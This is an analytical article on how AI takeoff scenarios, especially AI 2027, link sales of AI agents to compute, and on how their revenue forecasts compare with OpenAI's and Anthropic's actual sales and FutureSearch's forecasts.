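# Revenue and reinvestment assumptions in AI takeoff scenarios

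## How scenarios link sales of AI agents to computing power

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A narrative takeoff scenario is a story, with dates and numbers, about how that might happen. The best-known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025, when AI products are still unreliable, to superhuman AI in late 2027. OpenBrain represents whichever real company is ahead, and its rivals start three to nine months behind.

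OpenBrain earns its money by selling AI agents, which are AI systems that do multi-step work with little supervision and that customers can buy as a substitute for labour. The revenue helps pay for computing power ("compute"), which OpenBrain uses to build better AI that brings in more sales. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, now have enough of a sales record to test this part of the scenario.

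### Scenario, forecast and model

The *AI 2027* team wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded that version and repeated the process. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario, calls it a "descriptive forecast" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. But the scenario follows a single path that forks once near the end, and it gives no probabilities for the steps along that path.

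A probability forecast gives probabilities without telling a story. In the same group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The median is the date that he thinks the AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

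A scenario can differ from its writers' own forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level general AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the final text, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. That implies about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast, but a far smaller chance that every sale and every datacentre arrives on the date in the story. OpenBrain's revenue in a given year is therefore best read as a figure that fits the rest of the story. The scenario gives no margin of error for it, and a real company missing it would be only weak evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive.

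An economic model, by contrast, is a set of equations in which changing one input changes everything that depends on it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) comes fairly close to being one for *AI 2027*. It starts with the world's chip production, then estimates the leading company's share of it and that company's costs. Dean extrapolates revenue separately, from OpenAI's past sales and an expected market for "drop in remote workers", and presents it alongside the costs. So although higher sales lead to more compute in the scenario, changing the revenue figure in Dean's calculations would not change the amount of compute.

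Dean labels the revenue section an informed forecast, but warns that it depends far more on the story's rapid AI progress than the sections on chips do. It seems better to read the section as an estimate of what revenue would be if AI improved about as fast as it does in the story. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, makes the more modest assumption that compute keeps growing at its recent pace until 2030. It estimates the money, chips and electricity this growth would require, and does not predict when general AI will arrive.

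### Why a revenue figure at all

If Epoch AI's trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI says this spending could make sense if AI can automate a significant share of the economy's tasks, and revenue is the most visible sign that it can. In a scenario, revenue therefore pays for part of the compute and explains why investors would pay for the rest.

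It also gives readers something to check long before anyone can check a claim about superintelligence. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, treat each further quarter of very fast growth at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence about where AI is heading. They add that sales grow both when models improve and when customers catch up with existing models, so revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow. Good sales this year are therefore weak evidence that next year's model will be much better.

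### The loop in five steps

The mechanism that most of these stories share goes like this:

1. A company trains a better model.
2. Customers buy more, because the model does work that earlier ones could not do or could not do reliably.
3. The company has more money for compute, partly from the sales themselves and partly because investors see the sales and put in more.
4. Once it has served its customers, it has more compute left over for research.
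5. The research produces a better model, and the cycle starts again.

You and Bye call this the compute feedback loop, and the companies describe themselves in nearly the same terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls it a flywheel in which "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold and its revenue tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Friar concludes that more compute would have brought faster sales. That may be right, but growth in both doesn't show whether compute drove revenue or revenue drove compute, and Friar also writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears.

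None of the steps is automatic. A better model may bring in less money than its extra usage suggests, because prices fall. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announced an 80 percent price cut on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so customers must use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. Investors may also lose interest. In "Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* by the European think tank CFG, AI disappoints and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. Agents also use a lot of compute. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that buyers now run more agents through more steps and use more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on each task. This helps sales, but producing the extra tokens takes more compute.

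The third step also involves a delay, which matters a great deal if the takeoff fits into a single year. Friar writes that securing compute takes commitments made years ahead. A company can hardly use money it earns in the summer of 2027 to build the datacentres it uses that autumn. It would have paid for them with revenue from earlier years and money from investors, who based their decisions on what they expected 2027 to bring.

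### The arithmetic for one company

Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. One H100e is the AI computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most widely in 2024. Nvidia's later B200 counts as 2.5 H100e because its processing speed is about that many times higher. Dean considers the unit most directly relevant to training and a good proxy for running models, but for research agents Dean uses memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can produce text.

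A company's compute goes to two main uses. External deployment means running models for paying customers and other outside users. Internal use covers training new models, generating data to train them on, running experiments, and running AI assistants that help the company's own researchers. (Dean also sets aside a few percent for monitoring what the models do.) Three lines of arithmetic then carry the company from sales to research:

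- Compute spending = revenue × share of revenue spent on compute + outside capital
- Compute obtained = compute spending ÷ price of a unit
- Research compute = compute obtained − compute that serves customers

A hypothetical company has revenue of $20 billion in one year. It spends 75 percent of that, or $15 billion, on compute, and investors add another $15 billion, for a total of $30 billion. Its compute-to-revenue ratio, which is spending on compute divided by revenue in the same year, is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that outsiders are paying for part of the compute. If renting one H100e for a year costs $10,000, the company gets 3 million H100e. It uses 1 million to serve customers and has 2 million left for research. The first column below shows that year, and each of the other columns changes one thing about it.

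| | Starting case | Sales up by half | Serving costs down 20% | No outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20B | $30B | $20B | $20B |
| Outside capital | $15B | $15B | $15B | $0 |
| Compute spending | $30B | $37.5B | $30B | $15B |
| Compute obtained (H100e) | 3M | 3.75M | 3M | 1.5M |
| Compute serving customers (H100e) | 1M | 1.5M | 0.8M | 1M |
| Research compute (H100e) | 2M | 2.25M | 2.2M | 0.5M |

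Selling half as much again raises research compute by only an eighth. The reason is that the company spends 75 cents of each dollar of sales on compute, but 50 of those cents go straight back into serving the customer who paid the dollar. Only 25 cents reach research. In general:

- Research compute = [revenue × (share spent on compute − serving cost per dollar of sales) + outside capital] ÷ price of a unit

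If serving a dollar's worth of sales used up more than the company's whole compute share, every extra sale would shrink its research.

In this example, cheaper serving adds nearly as much research compute as the much larger rise in sales. Better models can lower serving costs. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped cut the company's end-to-end serving costs by 20 percent, the figure used in the third column. The largest effect by far is in the last column, where losing investors cuts the company's research compute by three quarters even though it keeps all its customers. The numbers are made up, and different ones would change the proportions, but the example shows why a scenario's revenue figure means little without knowing the margin on each sale and how much outside money accompanies the revenue.

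A rival company with its own customers and investors runs the same loop, so the loop alone does not explain why a leader would pull ahead.

### Annual revenue and run rate

Annual revenue is what a company sells over a calendar year. The run rate, or annualized revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The typical method, according to Willison (2026), is to multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve. The two figures differ for AI companies because their sales are not steady.

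Suppose a company sells $1 billion in December and its monthly sales then climb smoothly to $3 billion the following December. Its annual run rate, which is the latest month's sales times 12, is then $36 billion. Its revenue for the year is only about $23 billion, because sales were lower in earlier months, at about $1.1 billion in January and $1.7 billion in June. The run rate is more than 50 percent higher than the year's revenue. If monthly sales had grown by 10 percent instead of tripling, the run rate would have been about 4 percent higher than the year's revenue.

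OpenAI's 2025 figures are a real example of the gap between run rate and annual revenue. Friar gives a run rate of $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025, a little more than triple. Revenue for the year was $13.07 billion, according to an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises. That is at most 65 percent of the run rate, compared with 64 percent in the invented example. Comparing a company's latest run rate with a scenario's annual revenue therefore makes the company look well ahead of where it is. The formulas above also use annual revenue, because that is the money the company has to spend in the year.

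### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*AI 2027* measures the last step of the loop, from research compute to a better model, with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster does not by itself produce a multiplier of 100.

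The multiplier covers only better algorithms, not gains from adding compute. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. If the other half continues at its current pace, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter.

The multiplier also measures speed relative to ordinary research, and the progress it can speed up is limited. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a model of a given quality every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the remaining improvements became too hard to find.

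The multiplier matters to the revenue question because it creates a shorter loop, in which a better model speeds up the research behind the next one without involving customers. The higher the multiplier, the more research progress a company gives up by using compute to serve customers.

### The scenarios

*AI 2027* has the most detailed financial accounts. Its revenue figures draw on a separate study by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, of which agents OpenBrain might sell and at what prices. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues from trends in compute and algorithms and relies on AI revenue to justify ever larger clusters of chips. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a course of action instead of making a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments step in, and superintelligence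 arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. CFG's five scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates, so in some of them sales disappoint or no single company captures most of the sales.

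## AI 2027's revenue curve from 2024 to 2027

In Dean's calculations for *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's annual revenue grows 35-fold, from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. The 2023 and 2024 figures are OpenAI's actual sales, rounded, and the rest are projections.

| Year | Annual revenue | Multiple of previous year | Increase | Main product on sale in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1B | – | – | – |
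| 2024 | $4B | 4.0 | $3B | – |
| 2025 | $14B | 3.5 | $10B | Early agents; Agent-0 by late 2025 |
| 2026 | $45B | 3.2 | $31B | Agent-1, then Agent-1-mini late in the year |
| 2027 | $140B | 3.1 | $95B | Agent-3-mini from July |

The multiples fall a little each year, but the dollar amounts grow so fast that about 70 percent of the increase after 2024 comes in 2027. The forecast is also least certain for that year. *AI 2027* explains that its forecast through 2026 mostly extends existing trends, but that from 2027 AI speeds up its own development, which makes the trends much harder to predict.

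### What the curve rests on

Dean extrapolates from OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 sales, assuming that growth will slow only gradually because customers will pay high prices for drop-in remote workers. These are agents that a company can assign tasks much as it would a remote employee. Dean expects corporate customers to provide a growing share of revenue as the business shifts from selling a chatbot to selling these agents.

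Two years of sales give only one growth rate, here fourfold, and can't show how quickly it will fall, so the rest of the curve depends on Dean's judgment. Dean's growth multiple falls by an eighth in 2025, about 8 percent in 2026 and about 3 percent in 2027. Revenue in 2027 would be about $115 billion if the multiple fell by an eighth every year, and only about $46 billion if it fell by a quarter. In both alternatives, growth also slows gradually from the same two sales figures, but Dean expects agents to sell well enough to keep growth above threefold.

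Dean's forecast of $14 billion for 2025 was the least bold in the series. FutureSearch reports that OpenAI had $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and expected $12.7 billion in 2025, so Dean's forecast was about 10 percent above the company's own plan. Actual revenue was $13.07 billion, which is close to Dean's figure but a weak test of the method, because copying OpenAI's plan would have given a closer forecast.

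### How the sales fit the products

In *AI 2027*, agents are not yet widely used in mid-2025, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. By early 2026 several competing models match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Agent-1 is excellent at well-specified coding problems but poor at long tasks, even simple ones, so customers must break work into small pieces and supervise it. In late 2026, when rivals again seem to be catching up, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper and easier to adapt to particular uses. The US Department of Defense also begins to buy more from the company, though slowly.

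This is roughly consistent with revenue tripling in a year, but the price cut makes tripling harder than it looks. If a customer moves existing work from Agent-1 to Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much, OpenBrain loses 90 percent of the revenue from that work. Agent-1-mini raises revenue only if it brings in a great deal of new work, either from new customers or from existing ones who find many more uses for it.

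*AI 2027* also has a small problem with its dates. A footnote mentions the commercial success of "Agent-1 and its imitators" alongside a tripling of AI companies' revenues over 2025. But OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-1 until early 2026, so sales of Agent-1 can't have produced that growth.

The fit is worse in 2027. OpenBrain finishes Agent-2 and Agent-3 but keeps both inside the company, and the story has no major product release between Agent-1-mini and July. AI 2027 leaves out the smaller releases it expects, for brevity. In July, trailing American companies begin selling models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain has never sold that system, so customers can probably buy a better model from a rival for a short time. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-3 and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

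FutureSearch describes how the leading company could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027, with agents providing two thirds of it. Agent-3-mini is not yet on sale at that point in the story, so OpenBrain would have to earn most of that money from agents based on Agent-1, which needs careful management.

Reaching $140 billion for the whole year then requires even faster growth. Dean expects a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026. If it climbs steadily to $100 billion by the middle of 2027, OpenBrain earns about $36 billion in the first half of the year. The other $104 billion has to come in the second half, which means an average run rate of over $200 billion in the first six months after Agent-3-mini's release. A product that does most office work better than people do could conceivably produce such a jump, but the annual figures, whose growth multiples fall smoothly, don't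 show it.

### Revenue and valuation late in 2027

The text for July to December 2027 gives no revenue figures, but a panel beside it on the scenario's website updates as the reader scrolls. According to one critic's copy of the panel, in October 2027 OpenBrain has revenue of $191 billion a year and a value of $8 trillion. If monthly sales grew smoothly at the rates in the table above, the run rate in mid-October would be about $185 billion, so the panel's revenue figure agrees well with $140 billion for the year.

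OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion during 2025, according to the same footnote in *AI 2027*. That is about 70 times its revenue of $14 billion for the year. By October 2027 the ratio has fallen to about 42 times the run rate, which is still extremely high for such a large company. The valuation matters to the feedback loop because OpenBrain can raise money by selling shares, in addition to its revenue from agents. At $8 trillion, selling 1 percent of the company would raise $80 billion, more than half of its revenue for all of 2027.

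*AI 2027* gives little information about revenue after October 2027. In the ending where the race continues, Agent-5 designs software products in December that set off something like the dot-com boom compressed into a month. By mid-2028, people joke that OpenBrain's valuation has passed the moon and is on its way to Mars. The scenario gives no dollar amount for either development. Its one figure related to demand is that, by October 2027, AI does 25 percent of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. As an illustration, if those were 10 million jobs paying $60,000 each, the wages would total $600 billion a year, over three times OpenBrain's October run rate of $191 billion. Competition could push the price of AI labour far below the wages it replaces, and rivals would take some of the sales, but OpenBrain's run rate would not look excessive.

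### Four figures for 2026

There are several 2026 revenue figures for OpenBrain, so anyone comparing it with a real company has to choose one. *AI 2027*'s key metrics panel gives annual revenue of $35 billion, while Dean's table gives $45 billion. Elsewhere in the same document, Dean uses a $50 billion run rate as a reason to expect the leading company to start building its own datacentres.

The table below converts between annual revenue and run rate using OpenAI's ratios. OpenAI's annual revenue was about 62 percent of its year-end run rate in 2024, according to FutureSearch's estimates, and about 65 percent in 2025.

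| Figure for 2026 | What it measures | Matching annual revenue | Matching year-end run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35B, scenario panel | Annual revenue | $35B | $54B–$57B |
| $45B, Dean's revenue table | Annual revenue | $45B | $69B–$73B |
| $50B, Dean on datacentres | Year-end run rate | $31B–$33B | $50B |

The $35 billion and the $50 billion are therefore nearly the same forecast in different units. A fourth figure, $55 billion, is linked to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the scenario's writers compare its early predictions with events. That figure is almost exactly equivalent to the panel's $35 billion if it is a run rate for the end of 2026, but it fits none of the others if it is revenue for the full year.

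The $45 billion figure measures the same thing as the panel's $35 billion, so the two estimates disagree, and neither document explains why. It is also hard to reconcile with Dean's own $50 billion run rate, because a company whose sales triple in a year can't end that year with a run rate only 11 percent above its annual revenue.

Using $35 billion for 2026 would also make revenue growth speed up, from 2.5-fold that year to fourfold in 2027, instead of slowing. That arguably suits a takeoff story better than Dean's smooth row does. The lower figure would also leave OpenBrain unable to cover its 2026 compute costs from revenue, as it could with $45 billion, because those costs are $40 billion in both the panel and Dean's table.

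The safest figure to compare with a real company's run rate at the end of 2026 is $50 billion. For revenue over the calendar year, a range of $35 billion to $45 billion represents AI 2027's forecast more fairly than either number alone.

### Is two years a trend?

One reader complained in a forum discussion that the claim of revenue tripling every year seemed to come from two data points about a single company. The reply conceded that there were only about two years of data, but said that there was more than one reading per year. One of these readings is from FutureSearch, which estimated a run rate of $8 billion in March 2025, growing about threefold a year. This supports Dean's forecast a little, since it suggests that growth only had to continue at that pace to produce the multiples of 3.2 and 3.1 in the later years.

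More data from the same two years can't show whether that pace will last once the company is ten or thirty times larger. The complaint is right about the evidence available in April 2025, but that doesn't mean $140 billion was too high, because a trend based on little data can mislead in either direction. A forecaster writing on the AI blog *Planned Obsolescence* reviewed the predictions they had registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025 and found them "much too bearish about AI revenue".

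### OpenAI's own forecast

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique posted on a forum, objects to the size of the 2027 figure. OpenAI expected its revenue to pass $125 billion only in 2029, while the scenario has the leading company earning more than that in 2027. Both forecasts have revenue growing about tenfold from its 2025 level, but over four years in OpenAI's forecast and two in Dean's. The objection is serious because OpenAI knew its own customers and had good reason to sound optimistic to investors.

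By late 2025, revenue of $100 billion in 2027 was no longer an outlandish figure, though *AI 2027*'s $140 billion remained on the high side. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive hinted that the company's revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). He was not presenting a budget, and the figure is still well short of $140 billion. Metaculus (2025) forecasters, answering a question connected with *AI 2027*, gave a 54 percent chance of at least $100 billion in 2027.

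One of Dean's replies in the comments below the critique is that *AI 2027* forecasts revenue for OpenBrain, not OpenAI. OpenBrain's revenue is roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind's AI business, xAI and others, so a forecast for one company is the wrong comparison.

The statistics support Dean's reply. If three companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of earning $140 billion, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of them did. The true figure would be lower because the chances are linked, since general disappointment with AI agents would hurt all three. The reply is a weaker defence of the curve itself, which Dean built from OpenAI's sales alone and never adjusted upwards to allow for a different winner. Dean also acknowledges that the company with the most capable AI may not have the most revenue. OpenBrain is defined by its lead in capability,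 so its revenue could be lower than the highest among the companies. The reply explains why OpenAI's forecast doesn't set a ceiling, but it gives no particular reason to expect $140 billion.

### Revenue if the story's AI arrives

Dean's more important reply is that the $140 billion forecast assumes the story's rapid AI progress. Given that progress, Dean thinks the figure may even be conservative, and points out that Microsoft's division for office and business software already earns around $100 billion a year. Dean also says that if the critic only doubts $140 billion as a median forecast for the real world, "we all agree".

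This concession settles much of the argument, because nobody in the exchange defends $140 billion as the most reasonable guess about 2027 without the story's AI. If that AI exists, the figure seems defensible to me on the numbers above, because a company that spends half a year selling AI office workers that are better than humans should be able to earn more than Microsoft Office does.

Dean based the curve on OpenAI's past sales, not on the capabilities of the story's AI. Its growth is slowest in 2027, the year AI overtakes human workers in the story. A forecast that depended on the story's AI would probably show sales growth speeding up when Agent-3-mini appears. Assuming the story's capabilities makes the revenue figure easier to believe, but that assumption had only a small effect on the figure.

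Events in 2025 also suggest that capability and sales are less closely connected than the reply implies. AI Futures Project found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, yet OpenAI's revenue for the year was within 7 percent of Dean's figure. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion by autumn 2026, about what Dean expected for the end of that year. If sales can keep to the curve while capabilities fall behind, a company matching OpenBrain's revenue is only weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is on schedule.

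*Comments on “AI 2027”* criticizes FutureSearch for assuming a near-monopoly on agents. Dean answered that OpenBrain doesn't need a monopoly, since its lead over rivals should win it a large share of the market. The critic replied that even if the AI is very good, it will take time to sell. OpenBrain's lead is only three to nine months, and the critic argued that software contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more often take longer than that to close. The managers who sign them may never use the product, and may care more about choosing a safe supplier than about quality.

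The critic's evidence is thin, since it comes from slight involvement in two such sales and some checking online. Existing customers can also switch to a new model without negotiating a new contract, and those who pay by usage can increase their spending the same day. The objection is much stronger for companies that have never bought from OpenBrain. If one of them starts negotiating when Agent-3-mini comes out in July 2027 and takes nine months to sign, its first payment arrives in April 2028, after the story's takeoff is over.

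## FutureSearch's account of how a lab reaches $100 billion

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) describes how OpenBrain could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch started from OpenAI's position in early 2025 and sorted its sales into three lines: ChatGPT subscriptions for consumers, enterprise tools that help employees work, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and agents. Agents bring in about two thirds of the projected revenue.

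| Line | Early 2025 | June 2027 | Growth | Share in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8-fold | 15% |
| Enterprise tools | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6-fold | 18% |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125-fold | 66% |
| Sum of the lines | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3-fold | |

Agent revenue would have to double roughly every four months to grow 125-fold in about 28 months. Without revenue from agents, the other two lines would still grow fivefold, but only to $32 billion.

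FutureSearch gives a total of $99 billion for June 2027, which is $4.5 billion more than the sum of the lines in the table. The difference may be sales through the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models for a fee. The table has no line for the API because FutureSearch rejected it as a major source of growth.

### The record for growing from $1 billion to $100 billion

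To show that the total is possible, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) lists how long earlier companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. Microsoft took 28 years from 1990, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, six from 2017. The record time has been falling by about 40 percent per decade. A trend line through those five cases gives about 4.6 years for a company that reached $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did. FutureSearch's figure of four years is slightly faster than the trend.

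This is weaker support than it looks, because the list includes only companies that reached $100 billion. It shows how fast the most successful companies have grown, but not how likely a company with $1 billion in sales is to join them. *Comments on “AI 2027”* also objects that FutureSearch compares OpenAI with Google, Facebook and TikTok, whose products consumers can start using for free and without the long negotiations that slow sales to companies.

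OpenAI's growth is probably better evidence. Epoch AI (2025) found that the company's revenue run rate grew 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, when it reached $13 billion. Another 22 months at that pace would bring it to about $110 billion in June 2027. To reach the $99 billion total, growth could therefore slow only slightly, even though the company would be several times larger.

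### Prices and buyers

FutureSearch divides agent revenue among five kinds of work: assistants, customer service, knowledge work such as analysis and consulting, software engineering, and research and development. Assistants need a person to oversee them. FutureSearch treats the other four as replacement workers, which can cost far more because the buyer compares the price with a salary.

In early 2025, OpenAI's closest product to this business was ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription with at least 125,000 subscribers. FutureSearch mentions that basic agents might cost as much as $2,000 a month and software-developer agents $10,000, and that OpenAI had talked of charging $20,000 for "PhD-level research". SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, reportedly planned to spend $3 billion on agents and other OpenAI products.

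Revenue from each type of agent is its price multiplied by the number of subscriptions. In FutureSearch's more cautious median forecast, 1.1 million subscribers pay $200 a month for assistants by mid-2027, which comes to $2.64 billion a year. At FutureSearch's price of $10,000 a month, 150,000 software engineering agents, a number invented for illustration, would bring in $18 billion a year. That is nearly seven times as much as the assistants, from about a seventh as many subscriptions.

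The next table shows how many subscriptions OpenBrain would need for the full $62.6 billion if it sold every agent at the same price.

| Price per month | Subscriptions needed |
|---|---|
| $200 | 26 million |
| $2,000 | 2.6 million |
| $10,000 | 520,000 |
| $20,000 | 260,000 |

At $200 a month, OpenBrain would need more paid subscribers than ChatGPT had in spring 2025, each paying about ten times as much. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%—in Just Three Months* that ChatGPT had 20 million paid subscribers and at least $415 million in monthly revenue, or about $21 per subscriber. At $10,000 a month, about half a million agents would be enough, a tiny number compared with the world's office workers. Replying to the critic, Dean said that FutureSearch's exact breakdown mattered less than the general argument from price and number of subscribers. That argument works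 only as long as competition doesn't push the price down.

### FutureSearch's own forecast was $39 billion

In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch forecast OpenAI's run rate for mid-2027. Its median was $39 billion, with an 80 percent interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. That leaves a 10 percent chance of more than $70 billion, which implies a less than 10 percent chance of reaching the $99 billion in FutureSearch's own breakdown.

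Nearly all of the $60 billion gap between the two totals comes from agents, which bring in $62.6 billion in the breakdown and $3.7 billion in the median forecast. The median forecast also has $9 billion from enterprise tools and $5 billion from the API, which leaves about $21 billion from consumers, more than the breakdown's $14.5 billion. FutureSearch didn't expect customers to be hiring AI software engineers or researchers by mid-2027, but it was not generally pessimistic about OpenAI. In its much more pessimistic $11 billion case, revenue peaks in 2026 because of competition from Microsoft, departing staff and a shortage of datacentres.

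FutureSearch could hold both views because the breakdown describes where the money would come from if AI developed as it does in *AI 2027*. The $39 billion is a median across everything FutureSearch thought might happen, and its forecasters didn't expect the story's superhuman coders until around 2032. If they gave a hypothetical 5 percent chance to AI arriving on the story's schedule, and expected at least $99 billion whenever it did, all of those cases would fit into the 10 percent of outcomes above $70 billion. The median could still be $39 billion.

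Quoting only the $99 billion therefore presents FutureSearch's account of how a lab could reach that revenue as a prediction that one will, and overstates its actual prediction by a factor of two and a half. FutureSearch's chief executive was even more cautious in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, where he leaned towards the low end of the group's range for 2027, then roughly $10 billion to $90 billion.

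But FutureSearch makes the mistake easy to make. It concludes that OpenAI "could reasonably achieve" $100 billion, and the critical assumption it names is only that AI keeps improving at recent rates. *AI 2027* assumes much more, because in its scenario AI speeds up AI research. If recent rates of progress were enough, it's hard to see why FutureSearch would give the result less than a 10 percent chance.

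The $39 billion forecast was also much too low. OpenAI passed it in the summer of 2026, about a year early. FutureSearch (2026) now has a median of $95 billion for June 2027, with an 80 percent interval of $64 billion to $145 billion. It expects OpenAI to end 2026 with a run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion and then grow by 20 to 25 percent a quarter. The new median is almost the same as the old breakdown's total, but it doesn't depend on the AI described in the story. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) still forecast superhuman coders only in 2031.

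The new median also warrants some caution. It was $42 billion in June 2026 and more than doubled in five months, with most of the increase coming after a summer in which OpenAI's sales suddenly began growing quickly again. The median could fall a long way if sales stall.

### Would OpenBrain need a near-monopoly?

The critic doubted that OpenAI, without a significant technical advantage, could dominate the market for agents as it had dominated consumer subscriptions, while Dean expected OpenBrain's lead to win it a large share. Whether OpenBrain needs a near-monopoly to earn $62.6 billion from agents depends on how much customers spend on them in total. It would need 83 percent of the market if they spend $75 billion, but a quarter if they spend $250 billion. FutureSearch points out that the world spends trillions of dollars a year on knowledge workers, so agents would have to take over only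 a small part of that work to leave room for several large sellers.

Competition is a bigger threat to the price. FutureSearch expected little growth from the API because customers could easily switch suppliers, which pushed prices down. It didn't explain why agents would avoid this problem. An agent that knows a company's files and procedures may be harder to replace than a model alone, but if three suppliers offer equally good software agents, none of them can easily charge $10,000 a month. Dean's reply is strongest as an argument about price, because a lead of several months lets OpenBrain charge more for work that no other company's AI can do.

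The leading companies have turned out to be much closer together than in the story. AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the top American company was zero to two months ahead, instead of the story's three to nine. OpenAI didn't repeat its consumer success with businesses. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI's share of enterprise AI spending fell from about 50 percent in 2023 to between 27 and 29 percent in early 2026. In coding, Anthropic had 54 percent of the market and OpenAI had 21 percent.

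The critic was right about OpenAI's position, but the revenue didn't depend on a monopoly. Anthropic had a run rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, despite a strong rival in its main market. It also won more than half of spending on coding without a long lead, which supports Dean's claim that a better product brings a large share. It's much less clear that a lead this short can support prices close to a salary.

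### Which lines grew

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, written in April 2026, a year after the scenario, mainly compares the scenario's plot with events in politics and computer security. FutureSearch's forecasts for companies, from November 2026, are more useful for checking the scenario's revenue figures.

Consumer sales have grown roughly as the breakdown expected. FutureSearch estimates that OpenAI has 50 million paying subscribers. If each still pays about $21 a month, they bring in $12.5 billion a year, close to the $14.5 billion in the breakdown. But growth has become harder, with weekly users stuck at around 900 million.

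FutureSearch initially overestimated this line, putting paid subscribers at 27 million in April 2025 when the real number was 20 million. The critic noted this error and argued that a method that overstated consumer growth would probably overstate the other lines too. The warning was fair at the time, but it proved wrong about sales to businesses.

OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and overtook its consumer revenue, while the company's total run rate approached $50 billion. Enterprise sales were therefore probably running at $25 billion or more, compared with $17.4 billion in FutureSearch's breakdown for June 2027. This comparison overstates the gap, because OpenAI's enterprise figure includes its coding agent, Codex, which belongs under agents in FutureSearch's breakdown.

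Coding agents have sold far better than FutureSearch's median forecast, which assumed no sales of AI software engineers by mid-2027. The run rate of Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $500 million in September 2025 to $8 billion in May 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), and outside trackers put it near $15 billion by August. That is thirtyfold growth in 11 months, much faster than the breakdown needed, but by late summer growth had slowed to less than 10 percent a month. FutureSearch's median for May 2027 is $26.5 billion, 42 percent of the $62.6 billion it once assigned to all five kinds of agent together.

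The growth also went to a different company from the one in the breakdown. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (October 2025) described OpenAI as having moved strongly towards consumers, with a video app and shopping features, and Anthropic as concentrating on coding agents and using them heavily in its own research.

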